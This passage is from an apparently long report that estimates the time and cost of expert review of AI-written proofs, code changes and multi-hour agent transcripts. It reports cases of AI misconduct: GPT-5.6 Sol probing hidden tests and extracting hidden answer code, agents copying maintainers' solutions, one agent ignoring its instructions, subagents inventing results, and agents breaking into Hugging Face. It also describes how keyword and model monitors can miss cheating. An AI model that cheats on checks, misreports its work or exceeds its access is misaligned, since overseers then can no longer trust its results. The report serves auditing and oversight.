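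The organisers also changed the correctness score in the third batch to run from −1 to 1, so submitting nothing scored better than submitting a wrong proof. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this makes the burden of reading an incorrect proof part of the evaluation. Siege, a system from Anthropic, declined five of the ten problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). At about 11 referee-hours per proof, this saved referees more than 50 hours.

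Even at competition level, automated graders have been too generous to replace expert human graders. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a system described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) submitted six proofs. Model-based graders credited two of them, but the official human graders gave each of those two one point out of seven.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all written by an unreleased model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. Refereeing all 722 manuscripts would take about 8,900 hours if each took as long as a proof in First Proof's second batch. At $154 an hour, that would cost $1.4 million, or about $3,700 per result. The true cost is probably higher, because many of the manuscripts claim to settle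 well-known open problems, while First Proof's problems had human solutions of eight pages or less.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more and said it had found the problems in an internal audit. When papers build on one another, referees should start with the papers that the largest number of others depend on.

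About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's AI mathematics papers came with a complete proof that a computer had checked. Leech and colleagues reported that share on 10 October, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the same figure on 29 November. The Infobae article doesn't include a count of papers that an independent mathematician has read from start to finish. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain possibly serious errors. He is most worried about the majority that no computer has checked.

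More referees would not solve everything, because a specialist who can't follow a proof can't judge it, however many hours the buyer pays for. For example, a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand the paper on one of the colleague's favourite problems.

Refereeing all 722 papers would also not measure how reliable the model is, because OpenAI chose which results to release. It posed about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, so the error rate could be much lower among the published papers than among all the model's claimed solutions. An audit needs a random sample of all outputs, including unpublished ones.

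### What formal proof checking removes

The computer checks used Lean, a programming language in which people or models can write proofs so that software can verify every logical step. Mathematicians have long wanted this. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, ran to hundreds of pages plus extensive computer calculations. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, referees at a leading journal worked on it for years and still could not certify all of it. Hales then turned to formal checking.

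If Lean accepts a proof, nobody has to check it for a wrong step, which is the slowest part of a referee's job. But someone still has to confirm that the formal statement, including its definitions, means the same as the original problem. A model that can't prove a theorem may prove a slightly different one, and Lean will accept that too. Four days after OpenAI's release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals, according to Leech and colleagues.

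A formal proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. OpenAI released it on 8 September. Four weeks later, on 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the formal proof, written in Lean, did not correspond to the one in the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the problem may well be solved, but a mathematician reading the paper has no guarantee that its argument works.

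Lean can't check whether a result is new, either. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found existing solutions. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Graders also need to check that solutions credit earlier work. In First Proof's second batch, several solutions to one problem reused phrasing and even labels from the contributor's earlier paper without citing it. In the third batch, referees found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions.

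Without a usable formal proof, the hours needed for review grow with the document's length. OpenAI said in October that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI has withheld it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. At the pace of First Proof's referees, one reader would need 390 to 590 hours to review it, or 10 to 15 working weeks.

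Developers get some of this reading for free. Three computer scientists are examining OpenAI's claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems, and one of them says they are not being paid. They have also stressed that their involvement does not certify the result, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*. Experts will volunteer to check a result that could overturn their field, but they are unlikely to volunteer to check dozens of routine proofs in an audit sample.

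The table compares these cases, with costs calculated at $154 an hour unless noted. The proof times are estimates based on meeting schedules, and the last row is extrapolated from them.

| Output | Length | Review time per expert | Cost per review | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional deliverable | 6.7 hours of expert work | 109 minutes | $280 ($86 at median wages) | Patwardhan and colleagues |
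| Research report, every cited claim checked | 10,000 words, 60 claims | 5.7 hours | $870 | Worked example |
| Book summary, reader new to the book | Summary of a whole book | Over 12 hours | Over $1,850 | Wu and colleagues |
| Book summaries, reader knows the book | About 120 claims per book | No figure | $200 per book, as paid | Kim and colleagues |
| AI proof, June 2026 | Up to 12 pages | 4–6 hours | $630–950 | Abouzaid and colleagues |
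| AI proof, October 2026 | Human solutions of up to 12 pages | 3.6–5.3 hours | $550–820 | First Proof |
| Yang–Mills proof | 1,147 pages | 390–590 hours | $60,000–90,000 | Length from Hindustan Times |

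## Reviewing multi-file code changes

Programmers usually submit code as a pull request, a set of proposed edits that someone else reviews before merging them into a shared codebase, and AI coding agents now do the same. Unlike most long documents, a code change can be checked cheaply and automatically by running tests. Developers often use those tests as the proxy reward when they train coding agents, so an expert who audits the results has to look for what the tests miss.

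### What passing tests leave unchecked

A reviewer has to check that a change solves the problem in the request, breaks nothing else, fits the design of the codebase and won't be hard to maintain. Tests help with the first two, but only in the cases the test writer thought of, and they show almost nothing about design or maintenance.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, had an agent write a function that cuts up text without splitting emoji or other compound characters (*Research Update*, 2025). The agent's version passed all 26 tests written by the project's maintainers and did the same job as the human version. But it was longer, contained redundant checks and used new code to count characters when the project already had a function for that. Users would never notice the duplication, but the maintainers would have to keep two pieces of code consistent.

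To spot this fault, a reviewer has to know that the older function exists, in a codebase of 8 million lines. Review time therefore depends on how well the reviewer knows the code as well as on the length of the change. A simple model is

t = s + L/v

where t is the review time, s is the time spent understanding the request and the surrounding code, L is the number of lines changed and v is the number of lines the reviewer reads per hour. Suppose that s is 20 minutes and v is 300. A 17-line bug fix would take 23 minutes to review and cost $60 at the billed rate of $154 an hour. A 500-line change across many files would take two hours and cost $308. If the code were dense enough to halve the reading speed, the long review would take 3 hours 40 minutes, but the short one would take only three minutes more.

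### Test-passing code that maintainers would reject

METR's 2025 study used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and skipped the other three for lack of time. They judged none of the 15 attempts ready to merge, including four that had passed the maintainers' tests. Those four all came with inadequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or typing problems.

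METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a code change that passed its tests, about a third of the time the maintainers took to do the whole task. The estimate is a rough guess by people who didn't maintain the projects, and both projects have unusually high standards.

METR also excluded several attempts that had succeeded because the agent looked up the maintainers' own solution online. Reviewers can detect this only by reading the transcript, because a copied solution can pass every test and look excellent in code review.

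METR (2026) repeated the exercise with project maintainers. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to judge models' fixes for 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They did not know which changes were human-written, and they accepted only 68% of those. After adjusting for this, METR concluded that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

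The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. But the tests (the proxy reward) overstated progress between models compared with maintainers' decisions (the gold labels). Although Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work, because many of the additional passing solutions were badly written.

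A rejection rate can be misleading on its own, as the 68% figure shows. On average, the maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of their rejections were probably about small matters of taste. An auditor who asks only "would you merge this?" and has no human-written changes for comparison will report far too many failures. METR used 14% of its reviews on human-written changes.

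Even so, the reference sample has only 47 changes, so sampling error alone means their true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50%, but the true value could be between 42% and 62%.

The gap between test scores and the maintainers' acceptance rate also varied by project. After adjustment, test scores were 18 percentage points higher for one project and 43 for another. Because only one or two maintainers judged each project, there is no way to tell whether the code or the reviewers caused this difference. METR found no sign that maintainers became harsher or more lenient as they saw more attempts at the same problem, so an audit can probably have the same reviewers judge several attempts at a task, as with book summaries.

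METR asked the maintainers to record how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves. Those two times would give a review ratio for code, but METR published only the verdicts. By the formula above, the 343 reviews would take about 130 hours and cost about $20,000. The changes were also small. The human versions averaged 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in METR's 2025 study. There is much less evidence on changes across many files.

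### Review at a company where AI writes most of the code

Software companies' existing code reviews might give an AI developer free gold labels, but those labels would have become less useful every month at the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 changes between January 2024 and April 2026.

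The company met its target after ten months. The average active developer wrote 44.3 changes in April 2026, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of all changes as AI-written. But the total number of changes had grown 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

Reviewers kept up mainly by looking less closely. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. Meanwhile, the share of changes covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to about 84%.

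The average developer's monthly output rose from about 5,200 changed lines to 12,500. At 20 minutes per change plus an hour per 300 lines, carefully reviewing all of one developer's work would have taken 25 hours a month before the mandate and 56 hours after it, which is about a third of a colleague's working time. Each review would have cost about $200 at the vendor rate, ten times what the company spent per change on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool (about $19).

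Waiting times rose too. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and found that AI-written ones took 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of all merged changes took at least 66 hours from start to finish. This figure later fell, but only because more changes skipped careful review. Among changes that got a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before AI use rose sharply, at least 114 at the peak, and at least 73 in 2026. Nearly all of this time must have been spent waiting or revising the code, since even a long change takes only hours to read.

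In open-source projects, by contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' changes merged faster on average than human ones. The paper suggests that people may give agents narrower tasks. Changes from four of the five agents studied also drew more comments than human ones.

Many open-source changes get no visible review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 agent-written changes in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them, though maintainers may have read some of these without recording a review. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged changes written by people together with AI received no review or comment from anyone except the contributor.

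AI developers' public code shows a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers, and found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines on both human-written and AI-written changes. AI-written changes were less likely to get a human review, but this difference disappeared when the analysis accounted for who the contributors were. An auditor therefore can't assume that anyone carefully read the human-written code in the same project.

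### What merge and revert rates can show

When a merged change causes serious problems, developers often revert it, or undo its edits. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts fell slightly as a share of all changes, even though humans were reviewing less. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, once the researchers adjusted for how busy the developers were. The share of changes that merged fell from 91% to 85%. The paper calls this essentially flat, but the share that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%.

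These figures are decent evidence that the company didn't suddenly start shipping code that broke its product. If a large share of the new changes had failed at once, people would have noticed and undone them.

Revert rates are much weaker evidence about slower damage, because somebody has to notice a fault and trace it to a particular change before reverting it, and fewer people were reading the changes. Code that duplicates an existing function, like the agent's text-cutting code in METR's study, would probably never cause a revert. He and colleagues had no data on defects or outages and say they can't rule out a loss of quality. A steady merge rate isn't reassuring either when reviewers are approving more changes without comment.

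In an audit, revert rates work best as another proxy. They are free and cover every change, so a sharp rise would be a good reason to pay for expert reviews, though a flat rate wouldn't justify skipping the reviews.

### Reviewers who know the codebase

People who know a codebase can work on it much faster than people who don't. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment on METR's own code, in which contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to fix the same issues.

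If the same factor applied to review, a contractor would need 2.5 to 9 hours to judge a change that took a maintainer 30 minutes. At $154 an hour for both, the maintainer's label would cost $77 and the contractor's $385 to $1,390. The maintainer would still be cheaper at any rate below $770 an hour if the contractor took five times as long, or below about $2,770 if the contractor took 18 times as long. The maintainer would also be faster, and could deliver a verdict the same morning.

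The factor for review is probably smaller, because a reviewer starts with a finished change and a description of it, while someone fixing an issue has to find the cause, decide on a solution and get the project's tools working. But even if contractors took only twice as long as maintainers, it would be worth paying maintainers up to twice the usual rate. A contractor who doesn't know the codebase may also miss faults that a maintainer would see, and paying for more hours won't necessarily fix that.

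Contractors can learn a codebase, and the time this takes is spread over all the reviews they do afterwards. Suppose it takes 20 hours, after which they review as fast as a maintainer. This adds two hours per review if they do ten reviews, but only six minutes if they do 200. A buyer should therefore take audit samples from a few codebases and keep the same reviewers on them, though the results will then be weaker evidence of how the model performs on other codebases.

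Maintainers are the better choice for small audits, but there are few of them. METR recruited its four by cold email, and they covered three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified and 95 of its 500 problems. A vendor can hire more Python programmers, but experience maintaining a particular project takes years to gain. For a laboratory's private code, the people with this knowledge are its own engineers, who have other work to do.

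### Paying experts to check the tests

Experts can also check whether the tests themselves measure what they should. When OpenAI created the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second check of 138 of the 500, which one of OpenAI's models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team confirmed any fault they reported.

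OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Most often, the tests required details that weren't in the description. In one case they required a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for extra features, such as fixes for two bugs that weren't in the description. A model trained against tests like these would lose reward for good work and might learn to guess what the tests check for.

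The 59.4% applies only to problems that already looked suspicious, and amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of all the problems were invalid, or closer to 5% by a looser standard. The two estimates may differ partly because reviewers disagree about how much a programmer should be able to infer from an incomplete description.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter picked out 286 of the 731 tasks. Five engineers reviewed each of those tasks, and they judged 249 broken. A separate review, in which AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final decision, found 200 broken tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

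OpenAI hasn't published how many hours this work took. The table's estimates are based on an assumed half hour per review at $154 an hour, and leave out training, second checks and settling disagreements.

| Exercise | Problems reviewed | Engineers per problem | Reviews | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating SWE-bench Verified | 1,699 | 3 | 5,097 | $392,000 |
| Auditing SWE-bench Verified | 138 | At least 6 | At least 828 | At least $64,000 |
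| Auditing SWE-bench Pro | 286 | 5 | 1,430 | $110,000 |

On these assumptions, OpenAI spent about $785 for each problem it kept in SWE-bench Verified, and at least one in six of those was still flawed. Having more reviewers per problem may have helped the later audit, but knowing which problems to check also helped. If a strong model repeatedly fails the same problem, it is worth checking whether the test is at fault.

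This method finds tests that are too strict, but an audit for reward hacking has to find tests that are too lenient, which are more likely to be in problems that models pass. SWE-bench Pro probably has many lenient tests. The best models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten percentage points of that 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. Lenient tests may explain some of those passes, but models may also have guessed unstated requirements or seen the solutions in training.

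Human reviewers also added the most by catching lenient tests. They named inadequate test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent-assisted review. A developer with limited expert hours should probably spend some of them on tasks where the model's pass rate has recently jumped, and have the experts read both the tests and the code that passed them.

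Repairing a test improves every later score on that task. The SWE-bench Pro audit cost an estimated $110,000, which could instead buy about 550 reviews at $200 each. But a repaired test wouldn't have caught the duplicated character-counting code in METR's example, so a developer who cares about maintainable code also has to pay for some reviews.

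## Judging multi-hour agent runs

Experts can judge the result of a multi-hour agent run, such as a code change or a report, using the methods already described. But they may need the transcript to spot cheating, such as when the coding agents looked up the maintainers' own solution. Transcripts are so long that an auditor has to decide how much of each one to read.

### What a good result can hide

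Cheating is the best-documented problem. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it counted a run as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

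An agent can also ignore its instructions in ways that don't show in its work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, told agents to explore for a minimum time before settling on an approach. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled after five. Someone who read only its finished paper would probably not have known that it stopped early.

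Some runs reach the correct answer by luck. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which one agent sent questions to several worker agents. It asked for notable American character actors, and a worker spent eight search cycles producing Charlie Chaplin and then Marlon Brando, both wrong. Another question produced a different name, and the first agent asked whether that man was an actor. The worker identified him as a software engineer in its reasoning but answered yes. The final answer was correct, so a grader who checks only answers would pass the run, and training on that grade would reinforce the bad steps along with the good ones.

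### GPT-5.6 Sol's three scores

METR wanted to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The answer depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating:

- Counting the cheating runs as failures, which is METR's standard practice, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
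- Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

The highest estimate for the same model and the same runs is about 24 times the lowest. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

Part of the problem is that few tasks are long enough to estimate the top of the curve precisely. In January METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR runs each task six times, so about 186 runs cover the long tasks, and reclassifying a few dozen of them could change the estimate substantially. After METR discarded the runs that involved cheating, it had no data on several informative long tasks.

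How to score a run in which the model cheated depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Counting the run as a failure may understate what the model can do, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. But an audit of training is meant to check whether high scores reflect good work, so there the run is a failure even if the model could have succeeded without cheating.

Reviewers also need a written rule about what each task allows. METR believes its prompts and the exact wording of its instructions can affect how often models cheat. If the wording is vague, two experts can disagree about whether the same passage shows cheating.

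METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR reviews its agent runs. Models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs among about 1,000, then several people check those runs and decide their scores. A run in which the model cheated counts as a genuine success if it isn't flagged. The runs should take about a day, but the whole evaluation, including setup and repairs, typically takes at least one to two weeks.

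### How long a transcript takes to read

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that the average transcript is about 20,000 tokens long for SWE-bench Verified and about 100,000 for the newest training tasks. They expected the second figure to reach 500,000 within a year, because Epoch AI had found that transcripts were growing fivefold annually. Their company, Mechanize, sells training tasks, and longer transcripts support the essay's argument that laboratories should pay more for each one. The 100,000 figure also comes from Mechanize's own experience, so neither it nor the projection is independent evidence.

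English text has roughly 75 words for every 100 tokens. The table shows how long one expert would take to read a transcript at 240 words a minute, and what this would cost at the billed rate of $154 an hour.

| Transcript length | Words | Reading time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens | 15,000 | 1 hour | $160 |
| 100,000 tokens | 75,000 | 5.2 hours | $800 |
| 500,000 tokens | 375,000 | 26 hours | $4,000 |
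| 1 million tokens | 750,000 | 52 hours | $8,000 |
| 5 million tokens | 3.75 million | 260 hours | $40,000 |

If each of METR's 1,000 runs were 100,000 tokens long, reading them all would take about 5,200 hours and cost $800,000. An expert reading six hours a day would need more than four days to read a single 500,000-token transcript, and 20 experts each working 20 hours a week could read only about 15 such transcripts a week.

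Some recent transcripts are far longer than Mechanize projected. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,300 transcripts from July 2026. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens. The agents were unusually persistent, so these lengths aren't an average for ordinary training runs, but an auditor may have to deal with transcripts like these.

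These reading times are only a rough guide, because experts don't read a transcript at a steady pace. An expert can skim pages of installation messages, then spend ten minutes on one line of code or on a web page that the agent visited. Code and logs also contain fewer words per token than prose does.

Raw file size can be an especially misleading guide to review time. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) studied runs whose raw files averaged about 287,000 tokens for web research questions and 617,000 for software bugs. Annotators labelled them in 30 and 40 minutes on average, respectively. To read every word in that time, they would have had to read more than 7,000 words a minute. Raw files usually contain a lot of formatting and repeat earlier parts of the conversation at each step, and a reader can skip both. A developer should therefore strip transcripts down to new reasoning,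 actions and tool results before estimating review time.

### How long annotators take to label a run

TRAIL has some of the most detailed timings. Four people with experience in software engineering and debugging labelled 148 runs step by step. They recorded the location, type, evidence and severity of each error, and rated each run as a whole for reliability, security, planning and how well it followed instructions. They found an average of 5.7 errors per run.

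Machine-learning researchers then checked the labels in four rounds, which brought the total time to about 110 minutes for a web research run and 120 minutes for a software run. At $154 an hour, that time would cost $280 to $310 per run, about the same as a GDPval review. Deshpande and colleagues paid the annotators $12.66 per run, or $19 to $25 an hour.

The runs were short by current standards. The software runs averaged 33 steps, and the first annotator spent about 74 seconds on each step. At that pace, labeling a 1,000-step run would take one person about 20 hours, not counting the time to check the labels. The annotators didn't check anything outside the transcript, such as whether a web page supported the agent's claim. Deshpande and colleagues say such checks would have taken longer.

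In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), annotators visited the websites that agents had used. The study's dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures of systems in which several agents work together. Three experts spent a combined 84.3 hours on it, or 27 minutes per failure, which would cost $71 at the billed rate. The average would have been higher if the team had not left out most of one system's runs, whose long logs were too complex to annotate.

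### Judging the outcome and finding the fault

Zhang and colleagues' annotators already knew that every run had failed. They had to find the agent responsible and the decisive step, which the study defines by imagining a correction. Let Z = 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Now replace the action at step t with a correct one and adjust the later steps to follow from it. Step t is decisive if

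Z(original run) = 1 and Z(corrected run) = 0

If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts as the cause. In a long run, an expert has to work out what would have happened after each mistake, because the agent might have recovered from some of them. The three experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

An audit can often skip finding the step where a run first went wrong, because one clear case of cheating is enough to fail the run. Finding that step matters when the developer wants to repair the task or the training method. However, clearing a run can take much longer than failing it, because the expert has to look for cheating that may not be there.

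Annotators agree more often on where an agent made a mistake than on what kind of mistake it was. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently labelled 536 failures. All three chose the same faulty point in 74% of cases and the same set of error categories in 52%. The hardest category covered runs that had stalled or started repeating themselves, and the researchers wrote an explicit rule for it. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four expert annotators often disagreed about whether agents had properly established the facts they relied on.

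Model-assisted studies report higher agreement. The best known is the study behind MAST, a list of 14 ways multi-agent systems fail. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), MAST comes with more than 1,600 labelled runs from seven software frameworks. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) cites 94% accuracy for MAST's model annotator, measured against experts' judgments.

Raw percentages can be flattering when most labels are the same. If two reviewers each flag one run in ten at random, they will agree on 82% of runs. Many studies therefore report kappa:

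κ = (p − c)/(1 − c)

where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. The random reviewers would get a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

| Study | What annotators labelled | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Repair or Resample?* | Faulty point in the run | Three people | All three agreed in 74% of cases |
| *Repair or Resample?* | Set of error categories | Three people | All three agreed in 52% of cases; κ = 0.57 |
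| *The Collaboration Tax* | Whether agents established the facts | Four experts | κ = 0.40 |
| MAST, cited in *Ask Your Advisor* | Type of failure | A model and experts | 94%; κ = 0.77 |
| Huang and colleagues | Questions about steps | Two models | 91%; κ = 0.82 |

The last two rows don't measure how well people agree with one another. Two models may agree because they miss the same things. Huang and colleagues also compared only 22 answers from six runs.

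Discussion can produce better labels, but it hides the original disagreement. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators read complete transcripts of failed runs, discussed every uncertain case and finalised a label only when they all agreed, so their final agreement was necessarily 100%. An auditor who wants to know how reliable the labels are should save each expert's first verdict.

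A low rate of corrections doesn't prove that the labels are right either. TRAIL's reviewers changed only 5% to 6% of the steps they checked, which the paper treats as high agreement, but they were checking existing labels instead of labeling from scratch. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) later found that TRAIL's annotators had marked related errors in inconsistent places, and that some explanations contradicted the text they referred to.

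A fixed list of error types also encourages annotators to look only for what is on it. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), three annotators per run described in their own words what had gone wrong in 200 failures before they saw the list and chose labels. This takes more time, but an audit could do it on a small sample to see whether its checklist is missing a new kind of cheating.

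### Research graded by the original authors

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on work that takes researchers months. They gave each agent the central question of an unpublished AI paper, six days, $3,000 of model credits, and computing power for experiments. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original authors then graded the agents' papers.

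The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. The agents had run hundreds of experiments without human help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't support. A second attempt at one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems.

The graders already knew the questions well, as the readers in FABLES knew their books. Even so, Kirgis and colleagues say that grading this thoroughly takes days, which is why they could study only two papers. If a review took two to three eight-hour days, one verdict would cost about $2,500 to $3,700 at the billed rate, about as much as the agent's entire budget for model use.

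Ordinary conference reviews would be cheaper but less reliable. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the accepted ones.

The original authors also had biases. They knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. These biases probably didn't matter for two papers this weak, but for a borderline paper, a developer should add a second expert who doesn't know who wrote it.

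Kirgis and colleagues saved some expert time by screening out the papers from two pilot runs, which they judged too poor to send to the original authors. The first versions of the later papers were inscrutable, so they had the agents rewrite them before anyone graded them. Rewriting is a cheap way to shorten a review, but it can also remove evidence of how badly a model writes without help.

The team separately read the agents' code and the raw record of their model calls, which gave it information it couldn't have gotten from the finished papers. It found no significant reward hacking. In five cases, a subagent working under the main agent had invented or misreported results, but the main agent caught each one before the final draft.

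It was harder to tell from the logs why the agents failed. Some of the study's coauthors blamed a lack of creativity, while others thought the agents reasoned badly or got stuck on an early idea. The core team also disclosed that some of its members were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and that they might have more readily noticed failures that fit their expectations. The verdict that the papers should be rejected is much better supported than any of these explanations.

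### A record too large to read

In METR's August 2026 investigation, the record was far too big for the people available. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI going through the evidence.

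If all three worked eight hours on each of those days, they had 144 hours between them. The messages and files alone would have taken one person 194 hours at ten seconds each. Even if the transcripts had averaged only a million tokens, reading all 1,300 would have taken about 68,000 hours and cost over $10 million at the billed rate.

OpenAI selected the transcripts by keyword. It first searched for signs of the intrusion, which produced about 285 transcripts. For the team's third visit, it searched for the location of the message board that the agents had shared, which produced an overlapping set of 1,196. An investigator with only the first set would have had a much narrower view of what the agents were doing.

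METR checked its dataset's coverage by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in the dataset wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages, although most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity. An ordinary audit can use this check whenever agents leave a second record, such as server logs, that the keyword search didn't use.

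Models did most of the reading. The team used about $400,000 of free credits, mainly to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the transcripts and pick out passages for people to inspect. The models wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis. At 500 words a page, a person would need about 35 hours to read that much, or a quarter of the team's time on site. METR says that spot checks were difficult because the passages made little sense out of context, and that it had to place substantial trust in the models. It expects that some of the models' errors remain in the report.

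### A reading procedure

An expert can start with the result and, if the verdict is in doubt, read the transcript only until it is clear. If the result is bad despite a high score, the expert can record a failure and stop. Checking the result alone will miss successful cheating, broken instructions and lucky guesses. The expert should write down a verdict on every result before opening the transcript, so that the developer can count how often reading the transcript changed it and judge whether the reading is worth the money.

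If a run has a good result, the expert's next step is to read the passages that searches or models have flagged, such as those where the agent tries to open the test files or contact an outside server. This is the cheapest way to find known kinds of cheating. But a keyword search misses tricks nobody thought to search for, and a model may accept the agent's account of its own behaviour without checking it. The expert also needs to read the text around each passage, because reading a file of expected answers may be forbidden in one task and part of the job in another.

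Reading random passages can reveal problems that the flags missed, but it is much more likely to catch repeated misbehavior than a single decisive act. If an expert divides a 500,000-token transcript into 100 equal passages, reading ten of them at random takes 2.6 hours. The expert has about a 90% chance of reading at least one passage in which the agent misbehaves if there are 20 such passages, but only a 10% chance if there is one.

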